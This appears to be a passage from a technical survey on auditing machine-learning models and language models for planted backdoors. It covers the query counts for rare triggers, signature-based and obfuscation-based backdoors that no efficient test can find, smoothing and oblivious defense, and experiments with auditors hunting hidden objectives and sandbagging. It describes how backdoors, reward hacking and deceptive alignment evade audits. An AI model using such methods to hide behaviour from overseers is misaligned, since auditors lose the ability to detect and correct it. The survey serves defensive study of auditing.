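The tests in the previous section will not detect a backdoor that leaves all of a model's ordinary answers unchanged, unless one of their queries happens to contain the trigger. If the service is deterministic and the auditor has a perfect reference, a single query containing the trigger exposes the change, but finding that query is difficult.

### Counting the misses

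Suppose the auditor draws inputs at random, and each one meets the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. As with the markers for image classifiers, $m$ independent queries then all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To keep this probability at or below $\eta$, the auditor needs

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the trigger appears in one input in 1,000 and the auditor wants a 95% chance of detecting it, the exact formula gives 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 queries. With 2,994, the chance of missing the trigger is 5.001%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also lists 2,995. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, says detection "requires" 2,996 queries, but this number comes from the approximation on the right, which is always slightly too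 high, and the proof shows only that 2,996 queries are enough.

If each query independently has probability $\varepsilon=0.001$ of meeting the trigger, the first hit comes after 1,000 queries on average, but 37% of audits would still have found nothing by then. A cleverer analysis of the answers can't improve on this, because the answers are exactly those of the unchanged model until a query meets the trigger. After $m$ queries, the total variation distance between the auditor's records under the old and new weights is therefore at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so the false alarm rate and missed change rate of any test add up to at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For 100 queries this minimum is 0.905, compared with 1 for guessing.

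### The worst case on a finite domain

If there are only $N$ possible inputs, the auditor can test each one once. Feng and Stiller (2026) prove in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that an auditor who must never be wrong has to test all $N$. Suppose the auditor stops earlier, after answers that all match the reference. Those answers are consistent with both the unchanged model and a model that differs only at an input the auditor skipped. The auditor has to give the same verdict on both, so one verdict is wrong.

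Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Until a query hits the trigger, every answer is the one the auditor already expected from the reference, so an adaptive strategy follows a list the auditor could have written in advance. If the trigger is a single input, equally likely to be any of the $N$, a list of $m$ different inputs contains it with probability $m/N$. With 4,096 inputs, a 95% chance of detection takes 3,892 different queries, or about 12,270 random queries that may repeat.

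Srivastava considers triggers that cover a share $\varepsilon$ of a large domain. A secret polynomial assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves if the number is below $\varepsilon$. With $m$ random coefficients, the polynomial's values at any $m$ different inputs are independent. Each new query therefore hits the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however the auditor chooses it, and all $m$ queries miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, as before. This trigger needs as many secret coefficients as the auditor has queries, though cryptography can achieve a similar effect with a short key.

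Feng and Stiller also measured how often a limited search misses leaks. They trained versions of two Qwen models to memorise secret codes and refuse to reveal them, then tried all 4,096 prompts that a set of templates could produce. In 30 of the 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, at least one prompt made the model leak the secret. On average, an audit of 256 random prompts would find no leak in 41% of these 30 combinations. Most of the misses came from 13 combinations with at most seven leaking prompts each.

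They also tried a search that favoured the kinds of prompt that had already produced leaks. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection. It still missed every leak in 43% of the combinations, about the same share as random selection, because it had nothing to guide it until it found a first leak.

The results of even a complete search hold only under the conditions in which the auditor ran it. One combination leaked for a single prompt when Feng and Stiller sent the prompts in batches of eight, and for none when they sent them one at a time.

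### Noisy answers

If a service's outputs are random, querying the trigger once may not be enough to detect the change, because the auditor has to distinguish two distributions of answers. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies an auditor with a list of $M$ candidate triggers, at most one of which works. Ordinary candidates produce answers from a distribution $p_0$, and the working trigger produces answers from $p_1$. Let $\beta$ be the KL divergence of $p_1$ from $p_0$, which is the average evidence per answer that a candidate is not the trigger.

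The lower bound follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the model is unchanged and the auditor sends candidate $i$ an average of $n_i$ queries. The record then contains $n_i\beta$ nats of evidence against the hypothesis that $i$ is the trigger.
2. The $n_i$ add up to at most $n$, the total number of queries, so the average evidence over all candidates is at most $n\beta/M$. This also limits the evidence against the hypothesis that some unknown candidate is the trigger.
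3. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the total variation distance, which can be at most $\sqrt{n\beta/(2M)}$.

For a false alarm rate and a missed change rate of 5% each, the distance must be at least 0.9, which gives

$$n \;\ge\; 1.62\,\frac{M}{\beta}.$$

In the earlier example of a model that answers "blue" 90% of the time before a change and 88% afterwards, $\beta$ is about 0.002 nats. If the change affects only one of 1,000 candidate prompts, the auditor needs at least 813,000 answers, a thousand times the minimum for one known prompt. Testing every candidate in turn usually takes more answers than this, by a factor that grows with $\log M$, because the auditor has to set a stricter standard for each candidate. A 5% false alarm rate on each of 1,000 candidates would produce about 50 false alarms.

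This bound depends on each query testing only one candidate. Shihab and colleagues give a counterexample in which a program crosses an 8 × 8 grid by one of 3,432 shortest routes. An auditor can identify the route with 14 queries by asking for the next move at each square along it. The first answer rules out half the routes. In general, if the answers are exact and each query can expose at most $b$ of the $M$ candidates, the auditor needs roughly $M/b$ queries to identify the right one.

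A similar shortcut would work for some triggers in a language model. If the trigger is one word that works anywhere in a prompt, the auditor can put 100 words in each prompt and test 50,000 words with 500 prompts. When a prompt sets off the trigger, the auditor can find the word with at most seven more prompts by repeatedly halving that prompt's list of words. But if the trigger is one exact ten-word prompt, each query tests only one candidate.

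### Spikes and smoothness

When inputs are numbers, a rare trigger can take the form of a narrow spike. Suppose a ReLU network takes one input between 0 and 10, and the provider adds

$$s(x)=2{,}000{,}000\,\bigl[\max(0,x-a)-2\max(0,x-a-\tfrac{w}{2})+\max(0,x-a-w)\bigr],\qquad w=10^{-6}.$$

This function is a spike that rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 within a millionth of a unit, and is zero everywhere else. It takes only three neurons, which could be spare ones whose outgoing weights used to be zero. A random query lands on the spike with probability $10^{-7}$, so the auditor needs about 30 million random queries for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the queries are evenly spaced, about 10 million are enough, because the spike is too wide to fit between them.

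The spike can be this narrow only because it is extremely steep. Let $d(x)$ be the difference between the changed function and the reference, and suppose the auditor knows a number $K$, called a Lipschitz constant, for which

$$|d(x)-d(y)|\le K\,|x-y|\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

If the difference reaches height $h$, it can't return to zero within a distance of $h/K$ on either side, so the spike is at least $2h/K$ wide. With $K=1$ and $h=0.1$, the minimum width is 0.2, so 50 evenly spaced queries between 0 and 10 will reveal any difference larger than 0.1. If noise hides differences below 0.05, the auditor needs 100 queries.

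The same argument works with several inputs, but the grid grows exponentially. If 50 points are enough for one input, two inputs need 2,500 and ten need about $10^{17}$. For a small image with 784 pixels, the number of points has more than 1,300 digits.

For ReLU networks, no other way of choosing queries avoids exponential growth in the number needed. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) proved this in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* for a tester who knows only the architecture and a limit on the size of the weights. Whichever $m$ queries the tester chooses, a small ReLU network can produce a bump in its output that none of them touches. A network with the bump and one without it then give the same answers to all $m$ queries. With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error below about 0.001 everywhere would take more queries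 than there are atoms in the universe.

Deeper networks can require more queries because each layer can make the function steeper. If every layer can double the distance between two inputs, seven layers can multiply it by 128. Berner and colleagues also show that a grid of queries always suffices if it is fine enough for the steepest function the weight limit allows, but such a grid uses more queries than their lower bound.

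Narrow spikes can also occur without anyone planting them. In one experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a network on 100 samples to imitate another network with random weights. The largest error was about 11 times the average error because the random network had spikes between the sample points.

An auditor can't learn $K$ from the same queries, because if they miss the spike, the recorded outputs look smooth. Someone with the weights could calculate a limit on $K$, but an outside auditor would have to trust the provider's figure. For language models, even a trustworthy limit would help little, because changing a single token is already a large step.

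### Knowing where to look

An auditor who can guess what the trigger looks like needs far fewer queries. If a better choice of test prompts raises the trigger rate from 0.001 to 0.1, the number needed for 95% detection falls from 2,995 to 29. A wrong guess can lower the rate to zero, and then no number of queries is enough. The auditor can limit this risk by choosing between the targeted prompts and the original ones at random, with equal probability, for each query. 95% detection then takes 58 queries if the guess is right and at most 5,990 if it is wrong.

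Knowing which phrases are likely triggers helps mainly at the start of the search. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the trigger is among 1,000 suspicious phrases, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be any of a million other phrases. The first 1,000 queries give an 80% chance of detection, but getting from 80% to 95% takes another 750,000. An adversary who knows which phrases auditors consider suspicious will choose a trigger that isn't among them.

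Kaur proposes judging a search by two rates: how often it elicits the harmful behaviour from a model that has the problem, and how often it does so from an acceptable model. If these are 90% and 10%, a search that finds nothing divides the odds that the model has the problem by nine. If the rates for each prompt in a fixed list are 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the first rate in each pair requires a model known to have the problem. An auditor could plant triggers in an open model and count how many the search finds, but finding those would not show that the search can find other kinds.

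### What a clean test supports

If $k$ independent random queries all match the reference, the auditor can calculate an upper confidence limit on the trigger rate. At the 95% level it is

$$1-0.05^{1/k}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{k}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces limits of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Medical researchers use these limits for complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

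The table shows the limit for several test sizes, along with Kaur's figures for how often a model with a trigger would pass.

| Clean queries | 95% upper limit on the trigger rate | Chance of passing if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 60.7% |

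A limit of 0.57% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. Many triggers can also exist within the limit. In the experiment by Feng and Stiller, clean answers to 256 of the 4,096 possible prompts would still have been compatible with 46 leaking prompts.

The formula treats the queries as independent, but auditors often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 2,995 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones.

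An auditor may also want to keep testing after finding a difference, for instance because the provider has explained it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid even if the tester checks it after every query and stops when it is low enough.

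Li and colleagues imagine a gambler who bets that this probability is below some value $u$. The gambler's money grows slightly after each query that reveals no new kind of failure and shrinks sharply after each one that does. If the probability stays at or above $u$, the bets don't make money on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. Reaching that sum is therefore evidence that the probability is below $u$. Finding a new kind of failure can lower the true probability, so they start a new bet at every query and combine the results.

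All these limits apply to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Srivastava describes a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs but half of real ones, and always makes the changed model cause harm. After 100 random test queries, any estimate of the harm rate in real use will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models, safe or changed.

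To apply a test result to real use, the auditor has to assume something about how users' inputs differ from the test inputs. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common among users as in the test, a limit of 0.1% in the test becomes a limit of 1% in real use. Li and colleagues' method can also correct for a known difference between the two distributions. The difference can be large for publicly available safety tests. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covered ordinary use but not real attacks.

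An auditor can't reasonably assume that a trigger will stay rare if an adversary knows it. The adversary can put it in every message, even if the auditor would meet it only once in a billion queries.

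## Changes that no efficient test can find

An auditor who can guess what a trigger looks like may find it quickly even if it is rare. But a provider can use cryptography to plant a change for which no practical search finds even one affected input, even if the auditor knows how the trigger is defined and has a perfect copy of the original model. The provider holds a secret key that lets it produce affected inputs at will.

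Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company can tell a paying customer how to alter a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest training procedure produces a model $f$. A dishonest one produces a model $\tilde f$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn an input into a similar one that gets a different answer from $\tilde f$. A tester is an algorithm that sends queries to one of the two models, reads the outputs and then decides whether to report a change. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

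$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{reports a change}\mid f]-\Pr[\text{reports a change}\mid \tilde f]\bigr|\;\le\;\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. A quantity is negligible, written $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$, if it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible, but $1/\lambda^3$ is not.

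The first probability is the tester's false alarm rate, and the second is one minus its missed change rate. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 1 minus a negligible amount, so the tester does essentially no better than guessing. Unlike the earlier limit from total variation distance, which applies to every possible test, this definition limits only tests that finish in a reasonable time. Someone with unlimited time could still try every input.

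White-box undetectability is the same condition for a tester who receives the complete model, including its weights. Both definitions describe what happens as $\lambda$ grows, so for a key of a particular length, an auditor would need a separate estimate of how much computation a successful search would take.

### The signature argument

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, any training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from queries alone. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large prime numbers, which is fast, while recovering the primes from the product is thought to be hard for ordinary computers. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all modern cryptography assumes they do.

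The proof uses digital signatures, which can be built from any one-way function. The signer uses a secret signing key to produce a signature for any message. Anyone with the verification key, which can be public, can check whether a signature is valid for a message. A scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm without the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages of its choice.

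The changed model $\tilde f$ treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives the same answer as $f$ unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the key holder wants. Almost no input contains a valid signature by accident, but the key holder can add one to any input by changing only the part reserved for the signature.

To show that no efficient tester can tell the models apart, the proof turns a successful tester into a forger:

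1. The forger receives someone else's verification key, without the signing key, and trains an ordinary model $f$.
2. The forger runs the tester and answers all its queries with $f$.
3. The forger checks each query with the verification key and outputs the first one that contains a valid signature.

Until the tester sends a query with a valid signature, $f$ and $\tilde f$ give it exactly the same answers, so it can tell them apart only by forging a signature. A forger can therefore run the tester, with little extra time, and succeed with probability at least equal to the tester's advantage over guessing. If the signature scheme is secure, that advantage must be negligible.

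Suppose, for illustration, that each guess has a chance of $2^{-128}$ of containing a valid signature. An auditor who makes $2^{40}$ guesses, about 1.1 trillion, succeeds with probability at most

$$2^{40}\times 2^{-128}=2^{-88}\approx 3\times10^{-27}.$$

At a billion guesses per second, a tester would need about $7\times10^{21}$ years to have a 50% chance of finding the trigger. By the rule of three, a trillion clean answers would show only that the trigger rate is probably below about 3 in a trillion, a bound still far above the real rate.

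### What this adds to rarity

The counting bounds for rare triggers show that blind guessing fails, but some searches do much better by using the trigger's structure, for instance by testing many candidate words in one prompt. A trigger that requires a valid signature has no such structure. A signature with one wrong digit has the same effect as random digits, so the auditor never learns that a guess was close. Adaptive queries fail too, because any efficient strategy that worked could also be used to forge signatures.

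Even an auditor with a perfect reference, who can query both $f$ and $\tilde f$, can't find an input on which they differ. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this remains true when the auditor has the full description of $\tilde f$, including the verification key, because the auditor can use that key to check signatures but not to produce them.

For an auditor with only queries, a random 128-bit password hidden in the model would be as hard to guess as a valid signature. But anyone who sees the password used once can activate the backdoor on other inputs by adding it to them. A signature is valid only for its own message, so seeing even many examples doesn't help an observer activate a signature-based backdoor on a new input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

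An auditor who obtained one triggered input, perhaps from a log of real use, could still expose the change by comparing the served model's answer with a trusted reference. The theorem rules out finding such an input by search, but not receiving one from somebody else.

### The limits of the theorem

The theorem shows that undetectable changes exist, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce them, because someone has to add the signature check deliberately. The statistical tests described earlier can still detect ordinary fine-tuning.

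The change may also be visible to someone who can inspect the model. In the black-box construction, the signature check is an extra calculation that runs beside the original network, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say they made no effort to hide it. An auditor with the weights might therefore recognise the check and know that the model contains a backdoor, but be unable to trigger it.

The result also depends on the tester's computing power and on what the tester observes. If someone found an efficient way to forge signatures in a particular scheme, backdoors based on it would no longer be guaranteed undetectable. Under the definition, the tester sees only the model's outputs. A backdoor's extra calculation takes time and energy, which an auditor might be able to measure in some settings, but the theorem doesn't cover such measurements.

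Retraining would not reliably remove the change. If the training data contains no valid signatures, the signature check never activates, so gradient descent generally leaves it unchanged, much as it does the specially built equivalent networks described earlier.

### When even the weights are not enough

White-box results are harder to prove, and the known ones cover restricted kinds of networks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained first-layer weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) allows any training procedure but requires a later obfuscation step, which rewrites the model to make its workings hard to understand. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks that begin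 with a fixed random layer.

| Work | Networks covered | What the key holder can do | Which testers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | One hidden layer with random, untrained incoming weights, and cosine or ReLU activations | Change the answer to an input by adding a secret vector | Efficient ones, if certain problems about lattices (cosine) or about hidden patterns in random graphs (ReLU) are hard |
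| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network that the developer then obfuscates | Choose the answer to any input by altering it slightly | Efficient ones, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, and later layers that roughly preserve distances | For any input, find a distant one with nearly the same output | All testers, apart from a small advantage |

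In the 2022 proof, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Here too, a tester who could recognise the resulting weights could also distinguish truly random numbers from ones with a hidden pattern, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even a proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm would therefore not rule out a backdoor, unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

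This backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals the secret vector. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 paper didn't examine how much power the secret gives. In the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than those made with the key.

Kalavasis and colleagues build a backdoor using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour was the original. The backdoor is non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable. But an honest developer would have to obfuscate too, or the obfuscation itself would stand out. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe such constructions as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models in theory, assuming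 a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $d$ inputs to $m$ numbers, the total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored weights is at most about $\sqrt{m/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and $m=100$, this is about 0.01, so any test's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at least about 0.99. The distance is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they show that an efficient test can achieve about this advantage. Their bound also implies that an auditor would need the weights of roughly 10,000 independently trained models of this kind to collect strong evidence.

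The backdoor makes very different inputs get almost the same output, whereas the one in the loan example makes similar inputs get different answers. This could cause a matching system to treat two unrelated images as the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of very different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Someone with the key can confirm that the backdoor is there with two queries, so a developer could also use the backdoor to prove that they trained a model.

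These white-box results compare a backdoored model with the models honest training might have produced, not with a particular earlier model. If a provider replaced a served model with a backdoored one that had a newly drawn random layer, the answers to ordinary inputs would change. An auditor with a record of earlier outputs could notice the change, but couldn't tell the replacement from an honestly retrained model. The signature backdoor is harder to catch this way because it leaves all the recorded answers unchanged.

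### Smoothing the input

A user who can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Two proposed methods, smoothing and "oblivious defense", need only queries. A third, run-time detection, has so far been studied for a defender who also has the weights.

Smoothing replaces the model's answer to an input by its average answer to many slightly altered copies. If $\tilde f$ gives numbers between −1 and 1, the smoothed model is

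$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde f(x+t)\bigr],$$

where $t$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ input coordinates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two properties. The first is

$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert,$$

so a small alteration can't change the smoothed answer much. This holds for any $\tilde f$, however malicious.

The second property limits the loss of accuracy. Smoothing raises the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the function the model is supposed to learn. This bound assumes that the function is smooth and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. The user can also measure this loss directly on test data.

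Suppose there are 10,000 input coordinates, $L$ is 0.001 and the original average error is 0.05. With $\sigma=0.5$, moving an input by a distance of 0.03 changes the smoothed answer by at most 0.23, and the average error is at most 0.15. To get the same protection when an input moves by 0.3, the user needs $\sigma=5$. The bound on the average error then rises to 1.05, which is no better than always answering 0. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can also choose a backdoor that needs larger changes to the input.

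The user can only estimate the average by sampling. A standard bound requires 738 queries per input to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence.

Smoothing also has a weakness that larger samples don't fix. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker who wants to control the answer to one chosen input can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near it. The average over those inputs is then wrong too, while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Smoothing stops a small alteration to an input from having a large effect on the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right.

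The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for language models, since adding the single word "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer.

### Correcting answers without finding the fault

Oblivious defense avoids asking the model about the suspect input at all. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues introduce it with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

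$$C(x,+,y)=P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr).$$

For example, let $n$ be 100 and suppose that $P$ gives the wrong answer for $37+85$, which should be 22. With $u=58$, the user asks for $37+58=95$, then $85-58=27$, and finally $95+27$, which leaves a remainder of 22. The random number cancels, so the user gets the right answer without ever asking for $37+85$.

When $n$ is large, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3=0.614$. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the majority result. After 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. The user gets the right answer without learning which inputs were faulty, or whether any were.

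The correction depends on the errors being scattered. When $n$ is 100, an attacker who corrupted every addition that begins with 37 would make only 1% of all additions wrong, but the first step of the correction would fail every time. A secure method has to choose its queries so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random input. The attacker then can't corrupt many of the queries without making the model visibly inaccurate.

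Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues recover the correct answer at a backdoored input for some problems, including those where the correct answers are close to a linear function. In one dimension, suppose the correct answer is $2x+1$ and the model has a backdoor at $x=4$. The user queries 2 and 7, gets 5 and 15, and draws a line through the two points, which gives the correct answer of 9 at $x=4$. With many input variables, the method picks two random points on a straight line with the suspect input, chosen so that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the domain. It repeats this and takes the median of the resulting estimates.

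The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates, but the error grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. For polynomials, the error grows even faster.

These methods make no assumption about how the attacker built the model, and the user can check its average accuracy with a modest number of correctly labelled examples. Their essential assumption is that the task's correct answers to different inputs are related in a known way. If the correct answers had no pattern, answers to other inputs would not help the user check a suspect one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every task more efficiently than learning the task from scratch. Their theorems don't cover open-ended text, where nobody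 has a simple formula linking the correct response for one prompt to those for others.

A successful correction also doesn't show whether the provider changed the model, because corrected answers are meant to be essentially the same with or without a backdoor.

### Detecting a trigger as it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. Both players know a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size.

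1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function $\tilde f$ from the class. It must give a different answer at $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $\tilde f$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

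The defender gets the function's full description, including its weights, and can draw random inputs from the distribution. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

A simple class shows why defence can be possible. Let inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 10, and let each function answer 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. The original threshold is 5. To change the answer at 3, the attacker has to move the threshold below 3, which also changes the answers between 3 and 5. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the attacker can move the threshold by at most 0.1, so only triggers within 0.1 of 5 are usable. A random trigger falls in that range 2% of the time.

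In general, the outcome depends on the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The threshold functions have VC dimension 1, because they can never answer 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that, without limits on computing time, the defender's confidence can approach 1 exactly when

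$$\varepsilon=o\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)}\right),$$

meaning that $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer.

The defender does this by learning and voting. They draw a random sample of inputs, record the given function's answers, and use those answers to predict its answer to the suspicious input. They repeat this with new samples and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000. With samples of just under 20,000 inputs, at most a fifth of the samples contain an altered answer, and voting corrects for those. With enough votes, the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

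A rarer trigger takes more queries to find, but the defender can better predict what the answer should have been because more of the surrounding answers are intact. This prediction fails if $\varepsilon$ is too large for the flexibility of the class. When a class contains every possible function on 1,000 inputs, an attacker can change one answer, and the defender can't infer the original from the other 999. Large neural networks are very flexible. If one with 8 billion weights had a VC dimension of about the same size, the theorem would guarantee success only for backdoors that affected far fewer than one input in 8 billion.

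The learning-and-voting method uses only the function's outputs, even though the game gives the defender the weights. A user with query access could in principle use it too, if they knew the function class and had a suitable distribution of inputs.

### Why the trigger has to be random

The attacker in this game doesn't choose the trigger and must choose $f$ before seeing it. Without this rule, the attacker could disguise a backdoored function as the original. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that answer 1 for a single special input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger could make it the special input of $f$, then move the special input somewhere else at random to get $\tilde f$. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one random special input, and another input whose answer is almost always 0. No method could do better than guessing,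 even though the class of these functions has a VC dimension of only 1.

In this game the attacker chooses the task but the trigger is random, so the theorem doesn't directly protect against real attackers, who can usually choose their own triggers. Oblivious defense assumes the reverse, that the attacker may choose the input to corrupt but has no influence over the task.

Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it recognises signs of training and to act differently otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is weakest in its use of random triggers, since the inputs that set off deceptive behaviour would depend on the model and its training.

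### When recognising the trigger is infeasible

The general learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. But they prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. These circuits are networks of simple logical operations, and the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can defend all neural networks.

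In the proof, the attacker obfuscates the original function, whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The changed function differs from the original at only one input, the trigger. Christiano and colleagues compare the two through an intermediate version that treats the trigger as a special case but still gives the original answer there. Obfuscation hides the special case, so no efficient defender can distinguish this version from the original. Such a defender also can't notice when the answer at the trigger is reversed, because the correct answer looks like a coin flip to anyone without the full key. The defender therefore wins with probability barely above one half, despite having the complete circuit and the trigger, which is more information than queries alone would provide.

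This result, too, concerns the worst case in a broad class. Some narrower classes allow fast defences, but these read the function's structure and so need more than queries. The main example is decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and a backdoor affects at most one in $2^{40}$ of them. A triggering input must then pass through at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the changed one, since two shorter paths would share more inputs than the backdoor can affect. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input follows a path that long less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can reject inputs that take unusually long paths.

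Similar checks can fail for other kinds of function, such as logical formulas. One such check is to look for parts of the formula that receive unusual combinations of values when the trigger arrives. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which a formula differs from the original on a single input, but every combination of values at each step also occurs at least an eighth of the time on random inputs.

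## Experiments with auditors looking for planted behaviour

The undetectability theorems concern changes built around a secret key. Researchers have also tested how well auditors detect changes made by ordinary training. They plant a behaviour in a language model, so they know what it is and when it appears, and then ask people or an AI agent to find it. The auditors usually have no copy of the original model, so they have to recognise behaviour that an honest developer would not have wanted.

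### Audits by human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams with different kinds of access to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that read the model's internal values could recover the objective.

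The auditors in that game knew there was something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested whether auditors would falsely accuse honest models. They gave a team of three or four auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they scored below their real ability on certain tests. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could also query a weaker model they knew was honest.

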